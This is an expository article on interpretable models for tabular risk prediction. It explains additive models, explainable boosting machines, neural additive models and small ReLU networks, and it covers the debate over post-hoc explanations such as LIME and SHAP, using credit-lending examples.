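# Interpretability and accuracy of small ReLU networks and additive models in high-stakes prediction

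## The prediction task and the meanings of "interpretable"

Lenders, hospitals and courts often use statistical models to help them make decisions about people. These models use a row of recorded facts to estimate a risk, such as the risk that a borrower will default or that a defendant will be arrested again. Many of them are so large that nobody can follow how the facts lead to the estimate. Interpretable machine learning is the study of how to build models that a person can follow. Two families of such models for tabular data are additive models, whose prediction is a sum of separately plotted effects, and small ReLU networks, which are neural networks that can be rewritten exactly as a list of linear formulas.

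### A loan application

A lender deciding on a personal loan might have four numbers for each applicant: the share of available credit the person is using (the debt ratio), the number of late payments, the average age of the person's accounts in years, and the number of accounts in good standing. These are the *features*. The credit-scoring company FICO uses much the same ones, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). The *label* is what the lender wants to predict, here whether the applicant will default within two years. The lender fits a model to the records of past borrowers, for whom it has both features and label. The model then predicts a new applicant's probability of default, and the lender approves the loan if that probability is below some cut-off.

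Most models of this kind add effects in *log-odds*, defined as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, because a sum of effects on the probability itself could easily fall below 0 or above 1. Log-odds can take any real value, and log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. But equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises one applicant's probability from 21% to 30%, but raises a safer applicant's from 2% to only about 3.3%.

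A flexible model can memorise past borrowers, so the lender sets some of them aside, fits the model without them, and measures its quality on these *held-out* cases. The most obvious measure is the share of correct yes-or-no answers, but it makes a model look better than it is when one answer is common. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census records to identify people earning over $50,000. The model was right for 86% of the held-out people, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 76%, and the model found only 59% of the high earners.

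Two other measures are more informative. *AUC* is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC depends on who is in the test set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from fertility medicine in which many "obvious" cases in the sample had inflated the reported AUC. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the applicants it rates at 20% will default. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every predicted probability would leave the ranking of applicants, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a lender that set interest rates from those probabilities would lose money.

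### Three formulas, and what makes other models opaque

Logistic regression multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a fixed weight $w_j$ and adds the results to a constant:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Suppose the lender's constant is −3 and its weights are 0.03 per percentage point of debt ratio, 0.5 per late payment, −0.1 per year of average account age and −0.1 per account in good standing. An applicant with a debt ratio of 45%, two late payments, an average account age of three years and four good accounts scores −3 + 1.35 + 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −1.35, which corresponds to a probability of 21%.

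The trouble with fixed weights is that the tenth late payment has to count exactly as much as the first. An *additive model* (in full, a generalized additive model, or GAM) replaces each product with a curve, the *shape function* $f_j$, which a fitting procedure learns from the data:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Some additive models also include functions of two features, so that late payments can matter more for people who are using most of their credit.

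A *ReLU network* mixes the features before it bends anything. With one layer of $m$ hidden units it computes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \sum_{k=1}^{m} v_k\,\max(0,\; a_k + w_{k1}x_1 + \dots + w_{kd}x_d)$$

Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the features and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any one applicant, the units with positive sums are on and the rest are off, and the ones that are on add up to a linear formula. The set of units that are on is the *activation pattern*, and all applicants with the same pattern share a formula.

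A boosted ensemble, the usual choice where only accuracy counts, adds up hundreds of decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. A loan officer could read any one tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. But one extra late payment may change the path through dozens of trees, by amounts that depend on the answers to the other questions, and no single place in the model shows the total effect. Deep networks have the same problem because their computation is spread over millions of weights in many layers. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, call this *inference opacity*, where experts who inspect the model still cannot say why an input leads to its output. They distinguish it from *training opacity*, where nobody can say how the data produced these particular parameters. A small ReLU network removes only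 inference opacity, since its formulas may be easy to read even if nobody can say why training produced them.

### What a person can do with the model

"Interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning, and Lipton criticized papers for calling models interpretable without specifying in what sense. The word refers to at least three properties.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from the applicant's data and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. The four-weight regression above easily meets this standard, but a regression with 400 weights does not, even though it has the same form. Lipton therefore concludes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a large linear model or a deep decision tree.

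*Decomposability* means that each part of the model has a meaning. Additive models are the standard example, since each curve shows what one feature contributes. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) classify the explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves come from boosting small trees, as decomposable. The property depends on the inputs as much as on the model, because a loan officer learns nothing from a clear curve for an anonymous or heavily engineered feature. A part with a clear meaning can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the other features record old age, infancy or weak immunity.

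Lipton used *algorithmic transparency* to describe the training procedure. Fitting a linear model provably leads to one solution, while fitting a deep network has no such guarantee. Later surveys, including *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), use the term for a finished model whose path from input to output can be analysed mathematically. This later sense is the relevant one for ReLU networks, but it needs a stricter definition, because anyone with the code can run even a boosted ensemble and get its exact output for one applicant. Under the stricter definition, one must be able to compute the model's exact behaviour over whole ranges of inputs, for example which accepted applicants would be refused if they had one more late payment. A small ReLU network meets this standard because it is equivalent to a manageable list of linear formulas. It can still fail decomposability,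 since its hidden units need not stand for anything.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so any simulatable model also has the other two. That seems right only when the features make sense. A regression with four weights is easy to compute by hand, but it explains nothing if its columns are unlabelled. There is also no accepted way to measure interpretability, so Billa and colleagues did not measure it when they compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets.

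### The whole model or one prediction

A model is *globally* readable if people can understand how it treats everybody, and *locally* readable if they can understand a single prediction. A regulator or the lender's risk officer wants the first, while a rejected applicant wants the second. A model can have one without the other. For example, a decision tree with a thousand leaves is hard to understand as a whole, but the prediction for any one applicant depends on perhaps ten questions.

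An additive model's curves provide both a global and a local account. The full curves are the global account, and their heights at an applicant's own values are the local one. For a ReLU network, the local account is easy to obtain because it is the linear formula for that applicant's activation pattern. The global account is the full list of formulas, together with the boundaries between the regions where they apply. A person can read a list of five formulas but not five thousand, even though each applicant still has a single exact formula.

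US law requires lenders to give a local account when they refuse credit. Under rules that go back to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the creditor must send a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. For scoring systems, those reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) ties the requirement to the law's purpose of preventing discrimination, since a creditor that did not have to explain its decision faithfully could give an innocuous reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic.

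### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

A lender with an opaque model has to get its reasons from outside the model, usually from a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the prediction. The best-known attack on this practice is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019.

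The argument starts from the common use of "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the first one does. If the second model reproduced everything, it would be a readable version of the first, and the lender could discard the original. So if the lender still needs the opaque model, the explanation must differ from it in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person given the explanation for a single case cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. That person then has reason to doubt the model as well as the explanation.

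Matching outputs would not be enough in any case, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the linear model's predictions, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a linear model can use race to approximate a score that doesn't use it. Outsiders cannot check whether COMPAS uses race. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read directly, where the calculation itself is the explanation.

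The first step proves a little less than it appears to, because an explanation can be exact without covering every case. For all applicants who share an activation pattern, the corresponding linear formula is identical to the ReLU network, though it does not apply to other applicants. Rudin's dilemma therefore implies that a post-hoc explanation must be either wrong somewhere or incomplete, and an incomplete explanation with known limits may be all that one applicant needs. The objection still applies fully to approximations whose limits nobody has stated. The final step also needs the premise that a readable model of similar accuracy exists. Without such a model, the lender would avoid misleading reasons but make more wrong decisions.

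### The case for model-agnostic explanation

Two years before Rudin's paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* for keeping the explanation separate from the model. They wrote that a model is "inherently crippled" by the need to stay understandable. If the explanation method treats the model as a black box, the developer can use whichever model predicts best and later replace it with a better one without retraining its users. The developer can also explain the same prediction differently to different readers. They cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

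Their own method, LIME, works roughly like this on the loan applicant. It generates many variations of the applicant's row, runs the opaque model on each, gives more weight to the variations closest to the original, and fits a small readable model to the results. Formally it looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \Pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the opaque model, $G$ a family of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how badly $g$ matches $f$ near the applicant $x$, $\Pi_x$ the definition of "near", and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity. The hope is that a surface too complicated to describe as a whole is nearly flat close up.

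Ribeiro and colleagues concede that exact explanations may be necessary for legal or ethical reasons, and that a readable model may be preferable where a few carefully built features make it as accurate as the opaque one. Their main example of a task beyond readable models is judging the sentiment of a sentence, where the vocabulary alone is too large for any short list of rules to cover. Rudin's case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. On a loan application, the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and the two sides disagree mostly in their guesses about accuracy.

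Another defence is that explanations are approximate but that this doesn't matter much. Hatherley and colleagues point to an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the image. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to scientific idealisations, which can inform people without being strictly true, provided those people stay aware of where the simplification departs from the facts. That condition is hard to meet in lending, because the reader of a LIME explanation usually has no way to tell where it stops being usable, as an engineer roughly can with a frictionless model. A refusal notice also has to name the factors that counted in the decision, so it isn't enough for an explanation to be helpful.

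### When explanation methods disagree

Many practitioners run LIME alongside SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction. To calculate a feature's share, SHAP replaces other people's values for that feature with the applicant's own and averages the resulting change in the prediction over many combinations of the remaining features.

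For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants and 4,937 US defendants. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings in multiple cases. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which has twenty features, while the defendant data has seven. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, in 86% of responses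 they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

Explanation methods disagreed less on other credit data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. This difference would matter for a notice that lists only the principal reasons.

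Some of this conflict is less alarming than it looks, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this general point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the lender's four-weight regression gives an example. Suppose the average applicant has a debt ratio of 25% and one late payment. The weights rank late payments first, at 0.5 per payment against 0.03 per percentage point of debt ratio. SHAP, applied to the log-odds, multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average, which gives 0.6 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for late payments, so the debt ratio ranks first. Both calculations are exact, but the weights measure the effect of one more unit, while the SHAP values measure how much this applicant's differences from the average change the log-odds. Sarpong and Commey recommend that analysts confirm that two methods explain the same output,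 use the same reference point and have run long enough for their results to settle before reporting a real disagreement.

The example also shows a limit of readable models. The lender can read the weights directly, which removes approximation error, but someone still has to decide what to compare the applicant with.

However, approximation error does occur. Patel kept a forest of 200 trees fixed and repeatedly explained the same 120 predictions with LIME and SHAP. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, although the two methods had different computing budgets. Patel also rounded people's ages into bins before passing them to the forest. Depending on the bins, the SHAP figure for age changed markedly for between 45% and 94% of people while their predicted class stayed the same. The overall ranking of features hardly changed. Sarpong and Commey describe work showing that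 a developer can also deliberately build a model that discriminates among real applicants but looks harmless under LIME and SHAP, because both methods test it on artificial rows that no real applicant resembles.

Explanations can also conflict because the models differ, even when each model is readable. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to different models to test whether those that make equivalent predictions also receive the same explanation. Two additive models with the same AUC could likewise produce different reasons for rejecting the same applicant, even if each reason is faithful to its own model.

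### The claim that readable models need not lose accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She argues that complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features, once the data has been sensibly prepared. She cites FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest, where readable models performed as well as opaque ones and an additive model won a prize.

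The argument for this claim starts from the fact that a finite dataset rarely determines a single best model. Many quite different models come within a small margin of the best accuracy, and Rudin calls these the *Rashomon set*. A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a model simple enough to read. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it for any particular dataset, and Rudin grants that finding such a model can be computationally hard.

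Three years later Rudin and colleagues went further and wrote that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability". The statement has two qualifications. Very small models almost always lose some accuracy, which matters for any model short enough to work by hand. The statement also refers to the full process of building a model, in which people who can read a model notice and correct faults in the data, improving the next version. A benchmark on a fixed table leaves that process out. But they also maintain that readable models generally match opaque ones on fixed tables, which held-out data can test directly.

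## Fitting an additive model

An additive model can match the accuracy of an opaque one only if its curves are flexible enough to fit real patterns but constrained enough to avoid fitting noise in the sample. Splines, boosted trees and neural networks constrain the curves differently, so the same loan records can produce a smooth curve, a step function or connected straight segments.

### The formula and what it rules out

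In full, an additive model is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)\in S} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ is the expected outcome for a person with features $x$, which for a yes-or-no label is the probability of a yes. The *link function* $g$ converts it to the scale on which effects add. For loan defaults that scale is log-odds, while for a quantity such as a house price $g$ usually leaves the value unchanged. The intercept is $\beta$, and $S$ is a short list of feature pairs, which is empty in a plain additive model.

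The predictions alone do not determine the separate curves. If the lender raised the whole debt-ratio curve by 0.4 and lowered the late-payments curve by 0.4, every applicant would keep the same score. The curves are confounded through the intercept (Wood, *Generalized Additive Models*), so fitting software *centres* each curve to average zero over the training data and moves the difference into the intercept $\beta$. A height of 0.3 then means that the feature contributes 0.3 more log-odds than it does on average. A developer can also delete a centred curve without biasing predictions made from the remaining curves (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, *Neural Additive Models*, 2020).

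Without pairs, a second late payment must add the same log-odds for someone using 10% of their credit as for someone using 90%. In general, for any two values $a, a'$ of one feature and $b, b'$ of another, with everything else equal, the score $F$ must satisfy

$$F(a', b') - F(a, b') = F(a', b) - F(a, b)$$

Each curve can take any shape, but that shape cannot depend on another feature. Whether a relationship breaks this rule depends on the scale. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example $\log(x_1^2 x_3) + x_2 x_3$. The first term looks like an interaction but equals $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$, which is additive. The second term cannot be split this way, so a model needs a function of the pair $(x_2, x_3)$ to represent it.

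### Penalised splines

A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined at points called *knots*. The software writes it as a weighted sum of *basis functions*, $f(x) = \sum_k \beta_k b_k(x)$. The basis functions are fixed in advance, so the software only has to find the weights. With ten basis functions, the debt ratio becomes ten columns, and finding their weights is close to ordinary regression.

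A modeller could control the wiggliness by choosing the number of knots, but the result would then depend on where the knots fall. *On Bayesian Generalized Additive Models* (2023) recommends slightly too many knots together with an explicit penalty on bending. The software then maximises

$$\ell(\beta) - \sum_j \lambda_j \int f_j''(x)^2\,dx$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the observed outcomes. The second derivative $f_j''$ measures bending, so a straight line costs nothing. The *smoothing parameter* $\lambda_j$ sets the price. With a very large $\lambda_j$ the curve becomes a straight line, and if that happens to every curve, the model turns back into logistic regression. With $\lambda_j$ near zero the curve chases individual borrowers.

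The penalty is easy to compute because the integral equals $\beta^\top S\beta$, where the matrix $S$ depends only on the basis functions. For a numerical outcome $y$ and a given $\lambda$, the best weights are $(X^\top X + \lambda S)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $X$ holds the transformed columns. Fitting a yes-or-no outcome takes several rounds of a weighted version of this calculation.

Modellers usually let an automatic method choose $\lambda$. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) picks the value with the lowest estimated error on unseen cases. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) treats the weights as random and picks the value under which the data are most probable. *Estimating Semiparametric and Nonparametric Fixed Effects Panel Data Models with mgcv* (2026) explains that REML includes terms that discourage overly flexible curves.

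A standard spline applies one smoothing penalty $\lambda$ to the whole curve. When risk is flat over most of the range and then jumps, a penalty strong enough for the flat part rounds off the jump. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work on hospital data in which splines missed real details that tree-based curves captured.

### The explainable boosting machine

The EBM builds its curves from many tiny steps. Its main implementation is part of InterpretML, an open-source package from Microsoft Research. Leaving pairs aside, the procedure in InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* runs roughly as follows:

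1. Divide each feature's range into bins and start with every curve flat.
2. For the first feature, compute each borrower's *residual* (the outcome minus the predicted probability), fit a very small tree that uses only this feature, and add a small fraction of the tree's output to the curve.
3. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first.
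4. Stop when the error on a held-back part of the data no longer falls.

Suppose 20% of past borrowers defaulted, so every prediction starts at 20%. A cut at two late payments puts a fifth of the borrowers above it and the rest below. Of those above the cut, 40% defaulted, compared with 15% of those below, so the average residuals are 0.20 and −0.05. Dividing by $p(1-p) = 0.16$ converts them to approximate log-odds steps of 1.25 and −0.31. The EBM adds only a fraction of each step, called the *learning rate*, which InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives as 0.015 by default for classification. The late-payments curve therefore rises by 0.019 above the cut and falls by 0.005 below it.

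After thousands of rounds, the model contains as many trees as an opaque boosted ensemble. But each tree uses only one feature, so the software can add up all the trees for that feature and store the sum as a lookup table with one number per bin. The feature's curve is a plot of that table.

The small learning rate also affects how correlated features share an effect. Suppose a yes-or-no column is accidentally entered twice in a model with squared-error loss. With learning rate $r$, the first copy ends up with a share $1/(2-r)$ of the effect. At $r = 1$ it gets the whole effect and the second copy's curve stays flat, while at $r = 0.015$ the shares are 50.4% and 49.6%, so the order of the columns hardly matters. Current versions are no longer purely round-robin because they also insert *greedy* rounds, which boost whichever feature would reduce the error most. According to InterpretML, setting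 the parameter `greedy_ratio` to 0 approximates the defaults of version 0.5.0 and earlier.

Finally, the EBM repeats the procedure on different random splits of the training data, 14 by default, and averages the resulting curves. A jump that depends on a few borrowers appears in only some of these *outer bags*, so averaging shrinks it. Each averaged curve is still a lookup table, so the model stays as readable as before.

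### Neural additive models

A NAM uses a small neural network for each feature. Each network takes the feature's value, such as the debt ratio, and outputs the height of the curve at that value. The model adds these outputs and the intercept, and gradient descent adjusts all the networks together to reduce the prediction error. Agarwal and colleagues tested one version with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units per feature. They also penalised large outputs, which keeps a curve near zero unless the data support an effect. During training, they randomly switched off whole feature networks, which encourages correlated features to share an effect.

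With ReLU units, the sum of these networks is itself a ReLU network. With one hidden layer it is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{jk}\,\max(0,\; a_{jk} + w_{jk}x_j)$$

This is the ReLU network formula from the loan example, except that each hidden unit has a non-zero weight on only one feature. Each curve is made of straight segments and can bend only where a unit switches on or off, at $x_j = -a_{jk}/w_{jk}$. In a deeper NAM, no unit in any layer combines signals from two features.

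A NAM can therefore be rewritten as a list of linear formulas, as Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) observe of a related additive network in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*. But the additive restriction greatly reduces what a person has to read. With four features and ten hidden units for each, a NAM can have up to 11 segments per curve and $11^4 = 14{,}641$ different linear formulas. A reader needs only the four curves, which have at most 44 segments in total, whereas understanding an unrestricted network might require the full list of formulas.

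Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary training does not reliably fit jagged curves, even though such a network can in principle represent almost any curve. They took 100 evenly spaced inputs, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels. They tested only whether a network could reproduce this pattern, not whether it would generalise. A network with 1,024 ReLU units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data.

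Their remedy was the *exp-centred* (ExU) unit, which computes

$$h(x) = f\!\left(e^{w}(x - b)\right)$$

where $f$ is a ReLU capped at a maximum, such as 1. The slope is $e^w$ rather than $w$, so a modest parameter gives a steep rise. With $w = 4$ the slope is about 55, and the unit goes from 0 to 1 over less than 2% of one unit of input. The cap then stops it from affecting the curve further to the right.

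ExU units make jagged curves easier to learn but do not enlarge the set of curves that a network can represent. A ReLU capped at 1 equals $\max(0,z) - \max(0,z-1)$, so a NAM with these units is still a ReLU network. The difficulty of learning jagged curves also disappeared when the researchers computed each training step from the whole dataset instead of small batches. On real data, tuning selected ExU units for the intensive-care and card-fraud datasets, but ordinary ReLU units for the criminal justice, credit-score and housing datasets. Even on the intensive-care data, the two kinds were about equally accurate, though the ExU curves had more jumps.

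### Choosing which pairs to include

A table with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs, which is too many plots for a person to read. EBMs select pairs with FAST, a screening method that Lou and colleagues designed. FAST starts with the residuals of a model fitted without pairs. For each pair, it makes one cut on each feature, which divides the borrowers into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It tries every combination of cuts, keeps the best, and ranks the pairs by how much this crude model reduces the squared error.

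Suppose borrowers with many late payments and a high debt ratio default more often than the curves predict, with an average residual of 0.06. Borrowers with few late payments and a low debt ratio also average 0.06, while the two mixed groups average −0.06. If each group has 100 people, the average residual is zero among all borrowers with many late payments, and likewise for few late payments, high debt and low debt. Shifting either curve on one side of its cut therefore cannot reduce the squared error. The four-group model reduces it by $400 \times 0.06^2 = 1.44$, which is the pair's score. FAST keeps running totals for the bins, so it does not have to go through the data again for each combination of cuts.

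The EBM then freezes the single-feature curves and boosts functions of the top-ranked pairs on the residuals. In a test on 10,000 artificial cases with 11 true interactions, FAST ranked ten of them at the top in about ten seconds, while the slowest competing method took almost a week. But with 100 features and 1,000 interactions of various orders, FAST needed around a million cases to rank the pairs well, and it did poorly when there were fewer cases than pairs. A hospital with 3,000 patients and 100 measurements would have 4,950 pairs, more than its number of patients, so the order of the list is likely to be unreliable.

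Correlated features can also produce false pairs. If the debt ratio interacts with late payments, any feature that closely tracks the debt ratio will appear to interact with them too. Lou and colleagues created such a feature, with a correlation of 0.95, and FAST selected the false pair. Its weight fell quickly during boosting because the true pair was also in the model and explained the same residuals. Boosting can't correct the error this way if FAST fails to select the true pair.

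*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) uses small networks for both curves and pairs and trains them in three stages. The first stage trains all the single-feature networks, ranks their curves by how much they vary across the training data, and adds them back in that order, keeping the smallest number whose validation error is within 1% of the best. The second stage ranks pairs on the residuals with a method like FAST, trains networks for up to 20 of them, and removes the weak ones in the same way. The last stage retrains all the remaining networks together, because removing some and training in sequence can bias the rest.

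The second stage considers a pair only if at least one of its features was kept in the first, a rule called *weak heredity*. This saves time, but it would miss a pair whose features matter only in combination. Yang and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from the rule in their tests.

GAMI-Net also addresses an ambiguity that centring leaves open. A function of debt ratio and late payments could contain a pure debt-ratio effect that belongs in the debt-ratio curve, and moving it between the two would change no prediction. To discourage this, training adds a penalty proportional to

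$$\Omega(f_j, f_{jk}) = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j(x_{ij})\,f_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})\right|$$

which is zero when the curve and the pair function are uncorrelated over the $n$ training cases. Without such a separation, two analysts could fit equally accurate models and report different debt-ratio curves.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabDistill, a newer method that uses an opaque model to find the pairs. The opaque model is TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. It is a large network pretrained on many tables, and it can predict on a new one without task-specific training. TabDistill masks various combinations of features in TabPFN's input and records how the prediction for each row changes. A separate program uses these changes to estimate which features act jointly for that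 row. TabDistill then counts how often each combination appears across all rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM. The final predictions don't use TabPFN, so an error in this step can lead to a poor choice of terms but can't make the explanation of a refusal unfaithful.

Jia and colleagues compared nine selection methods, seven of them variants of their own, on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. TabDistill did best relative to FAST when the EBM could include only one interaction. In that setting, its average rank on absolute error in the regression tasks was 1.8, compared with 3.6 for FAST. FAST ranked slightly better on AUC in the classification tasks when the EBM could include five or six interactions. Ranks do not measure the size of a gain in accuracy, which may be too small to matter to a lender.

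TabDistill can select combinations of three features, which FAST cannot. For used Fiat 500 prices, it found a joint effect of longitude, latitude and model type. This effect is harder to plot because it needs a separate map for each model type. Jia and colleagues warn that the method can pass on the foundation model's errors and requires a lot of computation on large tables.

### Choices left to the modeller

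**Bins.** More bins let an EBM place a step where risk actually changes. InterpretML's developers allow up to 1,024 per feature by default and see little benefit in more. Too few bins produce broad steps whose edges depend on where the bins are divided. For instance, if each bin must hold about the same number of borrowers and most have no late payments, the last bin may group borrowers who have three late payments with those who have twelve. Very fine bins can produce spikes where there are few people. Yang and colleagues fitted an EBM to bank marketing data and got large swings they could not explain in the curve for clients over 80. Coarse bins work better for screening pairs of features, and Lou and colleagues found about eight to be best.

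**Smoothness.** Applicants who barely differ should usually get similar scores, which favors smooth curves, but real risk can jump, for instance at a blood-pressure reading above which doctors start treatment. Splines control smoothness through $\lambda$. In EBMs, `smoothing_rounds` sets the number of heavily regularized opening rounds that give each curve its basic shape. The default is 75 for classification and 500 for regression, and InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* uses 5,000 in an example. With too little smoothing, a curve has zigzags that change from one bag to the next. Too much smoothing turns a sudden step into a ramp, which overstates risk on one side and understates it on the other.

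**Number of pairs.** According to the InterpretML documentation, more pairs tend to improve accuracy, but the number should be chosen mainly for readability. It suggests fitting more pairs than needed and then dropping the least important. The default for classification is three pairs per feature, or 60 heatmaps for a table with 20 features. Defaults vary between versions of the documentation. For regression, the default is 0.9 pairs per feature on one page and five on another, so anyone documenting a model should record the number used.

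If the model omits an important pair of features, its single-feature curves blend effects that differ between groups. For example, if late payments matter greatly for people near their credit limit and hardly at all for others, the late-payment curve will have a moderate slope that is wrong for both groups. Including too many pairs produces heatmaps with isolated cells of high or low values, and the pair terms may absorb part of the effects that belong in the single-feature curves.

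**Monotonicity.** A lender may require that predicted risk never falls as late payments increase, because a dip would be hard to defend to a customer or regulator. Sudjianto and Zhang treat such constraints as a way to build expert knowledge into a model. In an EBM, the modeller can impose one after fitting by averaging the heights of neighbouring bins that violate it. If four equally populated bins have heights 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the second and third both become 0.45. EBMs have also accepted constraints during fitting since version 0.6.0 of March 2024, but the developers still prefer to correct afterwards, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. One reason to prefer this is that a constraint during fitting leaves the forbidden pattern in the residuals, and the model can then fit it through a correlated feature.

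A mistaken monotonicity constraint typically leaves a flat stretch in the fitted curve. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of FICO scores, using a little of one's available credit goes with a better score than using none, while heavy use goes with a worse one. Requiring that the score never rise with credit use would flatten the initial rise. Pair functions need separate attention because, even if the late-payments curve rises, predicted risk can fall as late payments increase if a pair function that includes them falls faster.

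**Sparsity.** A model with eight curves is easier to check than one with eighty, and the lender has fewer facts to collect. An EBM normally keeps every feature. Yang and colleagues tested one on artificial data with 100 features, only six of which mattered. The true effects accounted for only about 80% of the variation that the EBM's terms produced. GAMI-Net kept exactly six curves and two pairs. The data came from a smooth formula, though, which suits networks better than it suits an EBM's step functions.

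*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) simplifies the curves. For classification, it gives each numerical feature at most one low and one high threshold, so each curve has at most three levels. On liver-disease data, one resulting rule flags bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL. A clinician can remember such a rule, but bilirubin contributes the same amount to the score at 6 mg/dL as at 20, and a different amount at 5.9. Removing too many features can also make the remaining curves misleading, because a feature that stays in the model takes over part of the effect of a correlated feature that was removed. Removing too few leaves many nearly flat, wavering curves that someone still has to check.

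## Reading and checking a fitted additive model

A fitted additive model consists of an intercept and a set of curves, so anyone with the plots can reproduce a prediction by reading the height of each curve and adding the heights to the intercept. Interpreting the heights takes more care because a curve can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with its own feature.

### One applicant's score

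Suppose a lender's model has these values for one applicant. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.5 |
| Card utilisation | +0.9 |
| Past delinquencies | +0.6 |
| Length of credit history | −0.3 |
| Income | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.5 |

The total corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 38%. Card utilisation (the share of the card limit in use) raises the score most, followed by past delinquencies (late or missed payments). If the lender refuses the loan, these are the two principal reasons to list in the notice.

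Setting the delinquency term to zero brings the total to −1.1 and the probability to about 25%. Because the curves are centred, this is the prediction for an applicant whose delinquency term equals the average in the training data. A clean record would normally have a term below zero. If the curve's height at no delinquencies is −0.2, the total for a clean record is −1.3 and the probability is 21%. For a much safer applicant, removing the same 0.6 would lower the probability by less.

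The model's terms show exactly how the score would change if one term differed and the rest stayed the same, but they do not establish that this applicant would be a safer borrower without the late payments. Losing a job might have caused the late payments and might also cause a default, in which case a cleaner record would have changed the score without changing the risk.

### The pneumonia model

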